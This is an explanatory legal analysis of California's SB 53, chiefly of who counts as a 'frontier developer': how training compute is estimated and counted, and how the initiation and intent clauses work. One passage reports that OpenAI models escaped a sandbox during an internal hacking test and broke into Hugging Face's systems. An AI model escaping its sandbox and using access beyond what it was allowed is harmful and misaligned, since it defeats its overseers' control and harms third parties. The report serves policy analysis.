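# Who counts as a "frontier developer": training, starting to train, and intending to use enough computing power

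## What California's law asks of a frontier developer

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its state Senate bill number, SB 53, is a California law that requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is mostly a disclosure law. Companies choose their own safety practices, but the biggest must follow what they publish. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the Act's aim as producing evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. They add that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

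The Act's duties apply to "frontier developers", which it defines by how much computing power they have used, or intend to use, to train a model.

### Training and computing power

A foundation model is an AI model that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the process of finding values for them that work. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer's software gives the model a passage of text with the continuation hidden. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software compares those probabilities with the fragment that came next, works out which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes all the changes at once. A large training run repeats this over trillions of fragments, on thousands of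 chips, for weeks or months.

Two more kinds of training usually follow. Fine-tuning continues the same loop on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person, another model or an automatic test scores its attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

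The Act's threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Integer operations work on whole numbers, and floating-point operations work on numbers that the chip stores as digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation, which lets it handle very large and very small values. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips running without a pause would need about 116 days.

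The threshold is a total number of operations with no time limit, so a slow training run counts the same as a fast one of the same size. It is easy to mistake the threshold for a speed because the abbreviation FLOP sometimes stands for one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a staff analysis of SB 53 for a hearing on 11 September 2025, incorrectly spells out FLOP as operations "per second".

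The same staff explained that lawmakers count computation because progress in AI has come mostly from scaling, meaning the use of more resources in training, so the most advanced models at any moment tend to be the ones that took the most computation to train. A developer also has to reserve chips and money ahead of a large run, so it has a fair idea of the run's size before the model exists, whereas nobody can test what the model can do until it has been built. It also helps that few organisations can afford a run of this size. But computation is only a loose measure of danger. The committee staff conceded that, as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computation than it does now.

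### From SB 1047 to SB 53

That weakness helped defeat the first attempt, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener carried in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, build in the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called these requirements for cluster owners "know-your-customer rules" for cloud computing, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

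Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He accepted that the state needed safety rules and commissioned a working group to advise on them, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley.

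The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, under the motto "trust but verify". It compared possible thresholds for deciding whom to regulate by how early one can apply them, how well one can measure them and whether outsiders can check them. The group doubted that any single threshold would suit every purpose. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which starts from 10^25 operations but lets the regulator weigh other signs, and urged lawmakers to leave room to change the metric itself as well as the number.

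Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In the summer it still applied to "large developers", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in an earlier analysis that the Attorney General could update that definition by rulemaking. Amendments of 5 September 2025 created the two tiers, frontier developers and large frontier developers, and excluded foundation models below the computing threshold. They replaced the Attorney General's rulemaking power with yearly advice to the Legislature from the state Department of Technology. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

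The Assembly passed the amended bill on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a bill-tracking page. The Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. The definition of a frontier developer had reached its present form eight days before that final vote. The committee staff said that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

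This haste matters because California courts may turn to committee analyses when a statute is unclear, and this analysis is a poor guide. It paraphrases "frontier developer" as someone who "has trained, or plans to train" a frontier model and has access to enough computing power. The enacted definition mentions neither plans to train nor access. A company that owns the chips and plans to train a frontier model, but has not started, therefore does not clearly meet the enacted definition, even though it fits the paraphrase.

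The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for a sentence clarifying that a frontier developer's obligations do not cover models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but the enacted text does not include one.

### The definition, part by part

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added the definition to the Business and Professions Code in section 22757.11. The definition has four parts.

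1. The developer is "a person".
2. That person "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model".
3. For that model, the person "has used, or intends to use" a certain amount of computing power.
4. The amount must be "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

The chapter does not define "person". The term must include companies, since the Act describes an affiliate as a "person" that controls another or is under its control, and uses "natural person" where it means a human being. The definition does not depend on making a profit, selling the model or where the training takes place, and revenue matters only for the upper tier.

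The second and third parts each offer an alternative that widens the definition. "Initiated the training of" covers a person whose training is unfinished, and "intends to use" covers a person whose computing total is still below the threshold. Both parts concern the same model, so a developer cannot reach the threshold by adding up several unrelated small models. The total for one model includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

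The fourth part comes from the separate definition of a "frontier model", which is written in the past tense. A frontier model is a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A model built solely to forecast the weather would probably not qualify, however much computation its training took.

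The past tense fits poorly with the rest of the definition. Taken literally, it means that no frontier model exists until its training has passed 10^26 operations, so a person at an earlier point in the run has not yet "initiated the training of" one. The words "intends to use" would then have almost no effect. More likely, "frontier model" here means the model that the run will produce if it goes as intended. The Legislature's instruction to construe the Act liberally to serve its purposes gives that reading some support, but the statute does not settle the point.

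### Duties and penalties

A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have all the obligations of other frontier developers, plus additional ones.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, due by the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed | Gives its website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use | Summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under their framework |
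| Critical safety incidents | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, tells an appropriate authority within 24 hours | No extra duty |
| False or misleading statements | Makes no materially false statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk | Make none about carrying out or complying with their framework |
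| Covered employees | Does not silence or punish them for protected disclosures; gives them notice of their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Risk from internal use of models | No duty | Send summaries of any assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |

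Definitions and exceptions limit several of these duties. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is development or evaluation. A developer that keeps a model in-house therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on it. The rules on statements do not apply to those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A "covered employee" is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most of a company's staff. A panel that Newsom convened in the autumn of 2026 has recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees and shortening the 15-day reporting window to 48 hours, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, but neither proposal is law.

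The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

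The definition of "critical safety incident" builds on the term "catastrophic risk". It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

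In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated computing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public broadcaster KQED found that the Act did not require OpenAI to report the event, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. State officials also said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, although KQED described it as one for "the largest developers".

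The two tiers differ most in the civil penalty. Section 22757.15 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only against "a large frontier developer". The law firm O'Melveny also describes the penalty as one for large frontier developers. It applies to failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or violating the company's own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The Act sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that breaks the law by failing to publish its transparency report.

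The whistleblower rules have more force against the lower tier because they carry their own court remedies. An employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees, and a court can order temporary relief while a case is pending. Once the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

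Other state laws might fill part of the gap. The Act's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. This could be read to let the Attorney General sue a smaller frontier developer under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that violate other statutes. Attorney General Rob Bonta invoked that law in November 2026 when he sued OpenAI, a large developer, over the Hugging Face attack (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His office has said little about how it enforces SB 53 itself. When a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the Act in releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model, OpenAI replied that it believed it was in compliance, and the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

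## Counting computing power and deciding whose use counts

Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission (2025) includes both methods in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, as the "architecture-based" and "hardware-based" approaches. SB 53 requires neither, so a developer can choose.

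### Two ways to estimate the total

The estimate from the model uses a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is one of the text fragments the model trains on. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula includes only those "active" parameters. A model with 10^12 active parameters that trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a fifth more than the threshold.

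The estimate from the hardware multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, by the running time and by their utilisation, the share of the top speed that they reach in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose the developer of this model has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 1.7 × 10^24 a day. The run crosses 10^26 on about day 58 and ends on about day 69. (Whether the developer has duties before day 58 depends on what it has started and what it intends.)

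Near the threshold, a small error in an estimate can change whether a model appears to cross it. An outsider who assumed 33% utilisation for the same 69 days would calculate 9.9 × 10^25 operations and conclude that the model fell just short. A chip's top speed also depends on the number format. Many chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Act's threshold does not distinguish between the two.

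The formula counts the arithmetic that training needs in principle, while the hardware estimate counts everything the chips did, including work repeated after a crash. The gap widens in reinforcement learning, where the model may generate many attempts at a task before any weights change. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a developer who applies the formula only to the attempts used to update the weights will leave out the computation used to generate the others.

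Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count every operation the hardware carries out, including the many multiplications by zero that some training methods produce. They contrast this with guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which leave out recomputation, the repeat calculation of intermediate results that chips often discard to save memory. SB 53 has no rule on which of these operations count.

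### The cumulative rule

The threshold applies to a running total. Under California's statutory definition, the total includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is still below the threshold, but using another 10^25 for more fine-tuning a year later brings its total to 1.05 × 10^26, which is above it.

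An earlier federal rule, Executive Order 14110, used the same figure of 10^26 but left open whether fine-tuning counted. President Biden issued the order in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could exploit this gap by taking a model just under the threshold and fine-tuning it heavily on general data, instead of training a bigger model from scratch. The paper identifies a similar gap for "model expansion", in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the enlarged version.

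SB 53 adds up the computing power used in each stage, so it closes both gaps when one developer does all the work. But it doesn't adjust for efficiency. Pistillo and Villalobos cite computing power savings of 20% to 76% from expanding a model instead of training one of the same size from scratch. An expanded model could therefore match a model above the threshold while its own total stayed below it.

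The phrase "other material modifications" is ambiguous. It could mean that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are always material, or that they count only when they are material. A developer close to the threshold would be wise to count the computing power used for every modification.

### Failed runs, synthetic data, distillation and merging

A developer may abandon a run after 4 × 10^25 operations because the model has stopped improving, then start a new one of 8 × 10^25. Only the sum exceeds the threshold. The Act refers to "the original training run" in the singular, and to the computing power a person uses "to train the frontier model". An abandoned run trained a different set of weights, so under this wording it probably should not count. If the developer instead resumes from a copy saved partway through the failed run, the computation up to that copy helped produce the final weights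 and should count.

Casper and colleagues would count failed runs and discarded variants in full, since developers often reach a good model by training several and keeping the best. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude discarded branches. The stricter rule is harder to game, but a developer cannot know in advance how many attempts it will need, and one experiment may contribute to several later models. Casper and colleagues accept that it will remain unclear how to count basic research.

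Synthetic data, meaning text or tasks that one model produces to train another, raises the same kind of problem. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a recital to the EU's AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count, but California's list does not include it. California's total "shall include" the listed items, which may leave room for others, but someone would have to persuade a court that producing data is a use of computing power "to train" the model. The attempts that a model writes during its own reinforcement learning are an easier case because reinforcement learning is on the list.

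In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger model V3 had learned from. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by up to ten times. They suggest either regulating every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold or lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models made this way.

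The tenfold figure is weakly supported. Some of the examples behind it measure how much smaller the student model is, not how much less computation it took. The others show reductions in computation ranging from twofold to fiftyfold. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves warn that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure these reductions.

How SB 53 treats distillation depends largely on who trained the teacher. A developer that trains its own teacher with more than 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, even if it never releases that model. But it owes a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model, so it could release a small, capable student without publishing a report. If another company trained the teacher, the firm that trains the student may fall outside SB 53 altogether. The 2025 text of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, expressly covered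 models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, makes three copies, fine-tunes each with 1.5 × 10^25 and averages the results. Including the base model's training, each copy took 8.5 × 10^25 operations to produce, but the merged model took 1.15 × 10^26. The larger figure seems right because all three copies contributed to the final weights. However, the phrase "a preceding foundation model" is singular and doesn't indicate that the drafters considered merging.

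Developers can also get around the threshold by having a finished model do more computation on each answer instead of training it more. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training computation, though they concede that this makes every answer more expensive and so limits the workaround's appeal. They would convert the extra computation into its training equivalent and add it to the total. A practical objection is that users often choose how long a model works on a problem, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. SB 53 counts only computing power used for training.

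### Building on another firm's model

The hardest question arises when different firms carry out the original run and the later training. Suppose Firm A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and Firm B, which has no other connection with Firm A, uses another 3 × 10^25 to train it further. If only B's own use counts (the own-use reading), B is far below the threshold. If A's run counts too (the whole-model reading), the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and B is a frontier developer.

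The own-use reading is based on the words "the person has used, or intends to use" in the definition of a frontier developer. Firm B used 3 × 10^25 operations, and Firm A used the rest. In ordinary English, downloading a model does not count as using the computing power that trained it. The whole-model reading also makes part of the definition nearly redundant. A frontier model by definition takes more than 10^26 operations, so if A's operations counted toward B's total, the Legislature could have stopped at "a person who has trained a frontier model".

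*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was pending, relied on the same words. The person, "not someone else", must have used the computing power, so the post predicted that large companies would license a base model and customise it without being covered by the law. It also predicted that California would pass another law if the practice became common.

A reader replied underneath by quoting the cumulative rule, which is the best evidence for the whole-model reading. The rule includes "the original training run" without requiring that the same developer ran it, and the words "the developer applies" cover only the later modifications. "A preceding foundation model" can naturally mean one made by someone else. The definition of a frontier developer also refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which arguably include the cumulative rule. The language about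 use isn't entirely redundant on this reading, because "intends to use" still covers people whose training is unfinished.

The few legal commentaries on how to count computing power either lean towards including everything used to train the model, whoever used it, or do not address the question. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asked whether a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) must include the base model's pretraining. He answered, "The statute seems to say yes", but relied on the phrase "pre-training, fine-tuning", which does not appear in the enacted definition. *California SB 53*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, advises companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate the cumulative computing power, though this may reflect caution more than a view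 of the law. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) omits the words "the developer applies" when restating the rule, so the question of whose computing power counts does not arise.

Both provisions can keep their natural meaning if the cumulative rule decides whether a model is a frontier model and a person's own use decides whether that person is a frontier developer. The odd result is that Firm B's model would be a frontier model, but neither A nor B would be a frontier developer, because neither alone used 10^26 operations on it. A court following the Legislature's instruction to construe the Act liberally might adopt the whole-model reading to avoid that gap. The gap would be narrower for a company that is already a frontier developer because of another model. The duty to publish a transparency report applies when "a frontier developer" deploys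 a new frontier model, and the Act does not require the developer to have done most of the training.

The whole-model reading is harder to defend when a developer adds little computing power to a large model. For example, Firm C might add 10^24 operations to a model that took 3 × 10^26. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example would finish this in 14 hours, and a cluster of 500 would need 58 days. If the whole model counts, C has trained a model using 3.01 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier developer. So is a university group that adds a thousandth as much as C. Both would take on at least the lower tier's duties. This fits poorly with the Legislature's finding that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

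A court could avoid that result by holding that C's changes are not "material", but it would then have to decide how much change is enough, and the Act gives no figure. The own-use reading excludes C easily. Its weakness is that it also excludes a firm that adds 9.9 × 10^25 operations to the same model.

Curl recognizes the risk of covering too many firms. Airbnb makes heavy use of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Curl writes that Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service. That would require Qwen's total training compute to be above the threshold, and Alibaba has not disclosed the total. Curl proposes counting all of the model's compute but regulating only companies with a substantial AI development business. The Act contains no such test. He looks to the California Department of Technology to supply one, but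 the department can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature, as its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains.

The vetoed SB 1047 had an explicit rule for these cases. Using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained. SB 53 has no such rule. Legislators may have meant the cumulative rule to replace it, or may have decided to leave downstream firms alone.

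The own-use reading seems better on the wording alone, mainly because the definition refers to what "the person" has used. But the argument from the cumulative rule is reasonable, so a firm in B's position would take a legal risk by relying on the own-use reading.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has by its own account used more computing power to train its recent coding models than went into the model they are built on. It released Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot employees discovered the connection when they examined Composer 2, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor's Lee Robinson then said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model came from the base, as quoted in The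 Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May on the same base, and its product page, *Composer*, puts the company's own share of the computing power at 85%.

Cursor has not published the number of operations. If it contributed 85% of them, its own use would pass 10^26 when the model's total reached about 1.18 × 10^26. The two readings of SB 53, counting the whole model's computing power or only Cursor's own use, would therefore give different answers only if the total were between 10^26 and about 1.18 × 10^26. The choice of reading matters far more for a firm that adds a little to a very large model than for one that does most of the training itself.

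A rough estimate puts Composer 2.5 below the threshold on either reading. Kimi K2.5 has about 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens over two stages. The formula gives about 6 × 10^24 operations, not counting any reinforcement learning Moonshot did. If that is 15% of the total for Composer 2.5, the total is about 4 × 10^25. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power, which on this estimate would be well above 10^26.

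Composer may also fall outside the Act because a foundation model must be "designed for generality of output", and The Decoder described Composer 2 as a code-only model. A company could argue that a heavily specialised model doesn't meet the definition, even when its base model plainly does.

Cursor's methods also raise most of the counting problems. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks, with several attempts at each. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. For some of them, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program and Composer has to rebuild it. The agent's computation helped make the training data but did not adjust any weights. Cursor also trains Composer on its interactions with users and releases improved versions several times a day. Under a cumulative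 rule, the total for such a model keeps rising after release and could cross the threshold then.

### Rules that would settle the question

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold for models with systemic risk, the AI Act's most strictly regulated class. The modifying company's obligations cover only the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the test never applies to the original provider, whose later training always counts as part of the same model.

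Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower threshold. They would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training's computation, to exempt ordinary customisation but still count retraining presented as fine-tuning. They took the figure from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to the resources used in training. By that formula, 14.4% more computation reduces the error by about 2%, which they treat as the smallest reliably detectable improvement.

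Such a floor would remove the worst consequence of the whole-model reading, because Firm C's addition is only 0.3% of the original computation. But the scaling law describes pretraining, and reinforcement learning may not follow it. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one technique that greatly improved a model's performance with between 0.1% and 1% of the original computation. They also assume that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining, far below Cursor's 85%.

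Casper and colleagues care more about how the developer got the base model. They would count the computation a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, and exempt open resources it obtained for free. This is because the computation behind an open model is often impossible to trace, and because the model is already available to everyone as a starting point that no developer had to work for. They would still count a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the previous six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start the count from zero.

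| Rule | Firm B: 3 × 10^25 added to 9 × 10^25 | Firm C: 10^24 added to 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, own use | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| SB 53, whole model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer, unless the change is not "material" |
| SB 1047 | No new covered model, because the base was below 10^26 | No new covered model, because the addition is below 3 × 10^25 |
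| EU guidelines | Not a new provider: exactly a third, and the rule requires more | Not a new provider |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Fine-tuning counts, so the model exceeds 10^26 | Fine-tuning does not count |
| Casper and colleagues | Below 10^26 if the base was free and open, above if B bought it | Above 10^26 if C bought the base; left to regulators if it was free and open |

The exemption for free models is open to objection. Anyone can download Firm A's model, which is a reason to ignore that model, but what Firm B makes from it may be more harmful or less widely available. The distinction between free and purchased models is also unclear in practice. Kimi K2.5's weights are open, yet Cursor got its commercial licence through a partner company, Fireworks, according to The Decoder.

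Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the count does not discourage it. SB 53 makes no such exception and counts "any subsequent fine-tuning". Because developers could relabel ordinary training as safety work, the proposal depends on another of its principles, that developers give auditors an itemised report justifying each exemption and estimate.

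They also recommend a separate cost threshold, so that a model exceeding either the cost or the computing threshold would be regulated. A firm that buys synthetic data or model outputs may not know how many operations were used to produce them, but it knows what it paid. SB 1047 also had a cost threshold, but a model had to exceed both, which made the bill narrower. SB 53 dropped the cost test and kept only the operation count.

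## Starting a run and intending its size

In the earlier example, 50,000 chips reach 10^26 operations on day 58 and finish the run on day 69. SB 53 can apply before day 58 because its definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has "initiated the training of" a model (the initiation clause) and "intends to use" enough computing power (the intent clause).

A developer still below the threshold must meet both clauses. On day 10, the developer has performed about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the threshold, so it qualifies only because the operations it still intends to perform also count. A company that has only planned a run does not qualify, because it has not started training.

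### How the words got into the bill

The clause about starting a run is older than the one about intending its size. The July 2025 version of the bill defined a "large developer" as anyone who had "trained, or initiated the training of" at least one foundation model "using" more than 10^26 operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July. That wording left the status of an unfinished run unclear, because "using" could describe the whole planned run or only the operations performed so far.

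The amendments of 5 September added "has used, or intends to use". None of the legislative documents from that month seems to explain why. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 11 September hearing repeats the new definition, but its list of changes mentions only "narrowing and refining various definitions". Another staff analysis, published by the California Legislature, summarizes the September amendments without mentioning the clause. The hearing left little time for such details, since the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

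The drafters may have wanted to settle how the bill treated unfinished runs, and may also have wanted developers to know their legal position early. The July bill required the Attorney General, when updating the definition, to consider how far a person could determine "before beginning to train or deploy" a model whether the law would apply. The enacted version gives the same instruction to the Department of Technology. A developer knows its plans on the first day of a run but cannot yet know how many operations the run will end up using.

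A third possibility is that the drafters were thinking mainly about whose operations count, and added "intends to use" so that the narrower wording would not exclude anyone still in the middle of a run. The new words also tie the operations to "the person", which narrows the definition, and the committee staff presented the September changes as concessions to the bill's opponents.

Lawyers have paid little attention to the intent clause. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) both mention the initiation clause but omit the intent clause. A company that relied on either summary could easily conclude it had no duties until its run passed 10^26 operations.

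### What counts as starting

SB 53 does not define "initiated", and several events could count as the start of a large run. The board approves a budget, staff reserve chips, and engineers prepare the data and train small test models. Someone then launches the main job, and the software makes its first change to the model's weights.

Launching the main training job best fits the wording of the initiation clause, because training means adjusting a model's weights, and that doesn't begin until launch. Approving a budget or reserving chips makes training likely, but the company can still cancel. Those steps are also evidence of what the company intends, so if they counted as starting, the initiation clause would add almost nothing to the intent clause.

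The vetoed SB 1047 supports this reading. According to the July analysis, it would have required developers to put safety protocols in place "before initiating training", which implies that a company could already be preparing a run before initiating it. Senator Wiener carried both bills, so "initiate" probably has the same meaning in each.

One can argue that a developer initiates a run earlier, when an executive signs the order for it, because to initiate something can mean to set it in motion. The Act's instruction to construe it liberally somewhat supports this argument. But the drafters did not copy the existing wording that covered mere plans in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" certain powerful models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes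 that phrase in its survey of definitions.

Before a large training run, engineers usually train a series of much smaller models to predict how the large one will perform. Each small model has its own weights, so training it does not start the training of the large one. A trial of the full-size model can start it, depending on whether engineers keep the weights. Suppose they run the model for a day to test the chips. If they keep the weights and continue, the trial was the first day of the run. If they discard the weights and begin again, the trial trained a model that they never meant to take past 1.7 × 10^24 operations. They may not know in advance which they will do, so a cautious company would treat the first full-size launch as the start.

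### A model that does not exist yet

The definition of a frontier model uses the past tense, "was trained", which is hard to apply to a run that has only started. If the phrase is taken literally, nobody can have initiated the training of a frontier model until day 58.

The initiation clause would then matter only for the last 11 days, after the model has passed the threshold and before training ends. The intent clause would have even less effect, because from day 58 the developer "has used" enough computing power and its intentions no longer matter. The one exception is a firm that takes another company's model, already trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and plans to add more than 10^26 of its own. That model is already a frontier model, so the firm's plans would count from its first day of training even on the literal reading. But it would be odd for the Legislature to have written the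 intent clause for that case alone.

The more sensible reading counts the model that the run will produce if it goes to plan. In ordinary English, a builder who has finished ten floors of a planned 60-storey tower has started building a 60-storey tower, although no such tower exists yet. Other parts of the Act use "frontier model" similarly. Giving outsiders access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" is not deployment, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "development" of a frontier model. These passages are not conclusive, since a developer can also go on developing a model that has already passed the threshold.

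A court could instead decide with hindsight that, if the finished model took more than 10^26 operations, its developer had initiated the training of a frontier model on day 1. This reading is closer to the definition's past tense and still gives the initiation clause an effect. But on day 10 the developer would not know whether it had duties, and it could break rules that only later proved to apply. The reading would also make the developer's intentions irrelevant, although the definition expressly mentions them.

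Counting the intended model seems the best of these readings. Its drawback is that whether something is a frontier model then depends partly on what people at the company intend, and most of the Act's duties use that term. A court might accept intended models when deciding who is a frontier developer but insist on the literal definition when deciding, say, which incidents a developer must report. The law's scope is still unsettled, and Ziosi and colleagues include the question of which companies it should cover among the choices California makes at the start of implementation.

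### Four runs

The choice of reading changes the dates in three of the following four cases. All of them use the same 50,000 chips.

| Run | If the intended model counts | If only a model past 10^26 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Planned at 1.2 × 10^26 and now on day 10 | Frontier developer since day 1 | Not yet; becomes one on day 58 |
| Planned at 1.2 × 10^26 but abandoned at 4 × 10^25, on day 23 | Frontier developer from day 1 to day 23 | Never a frontier developer |
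| Planned at 8 × 10^25; on day 40 the company extends it to 1.2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer from day 40 | Frontier developer from day 58 |
| Finished above 10^26 years ago; the firm has since left the AI business | Still a frontier developer | Still a frontier developer |

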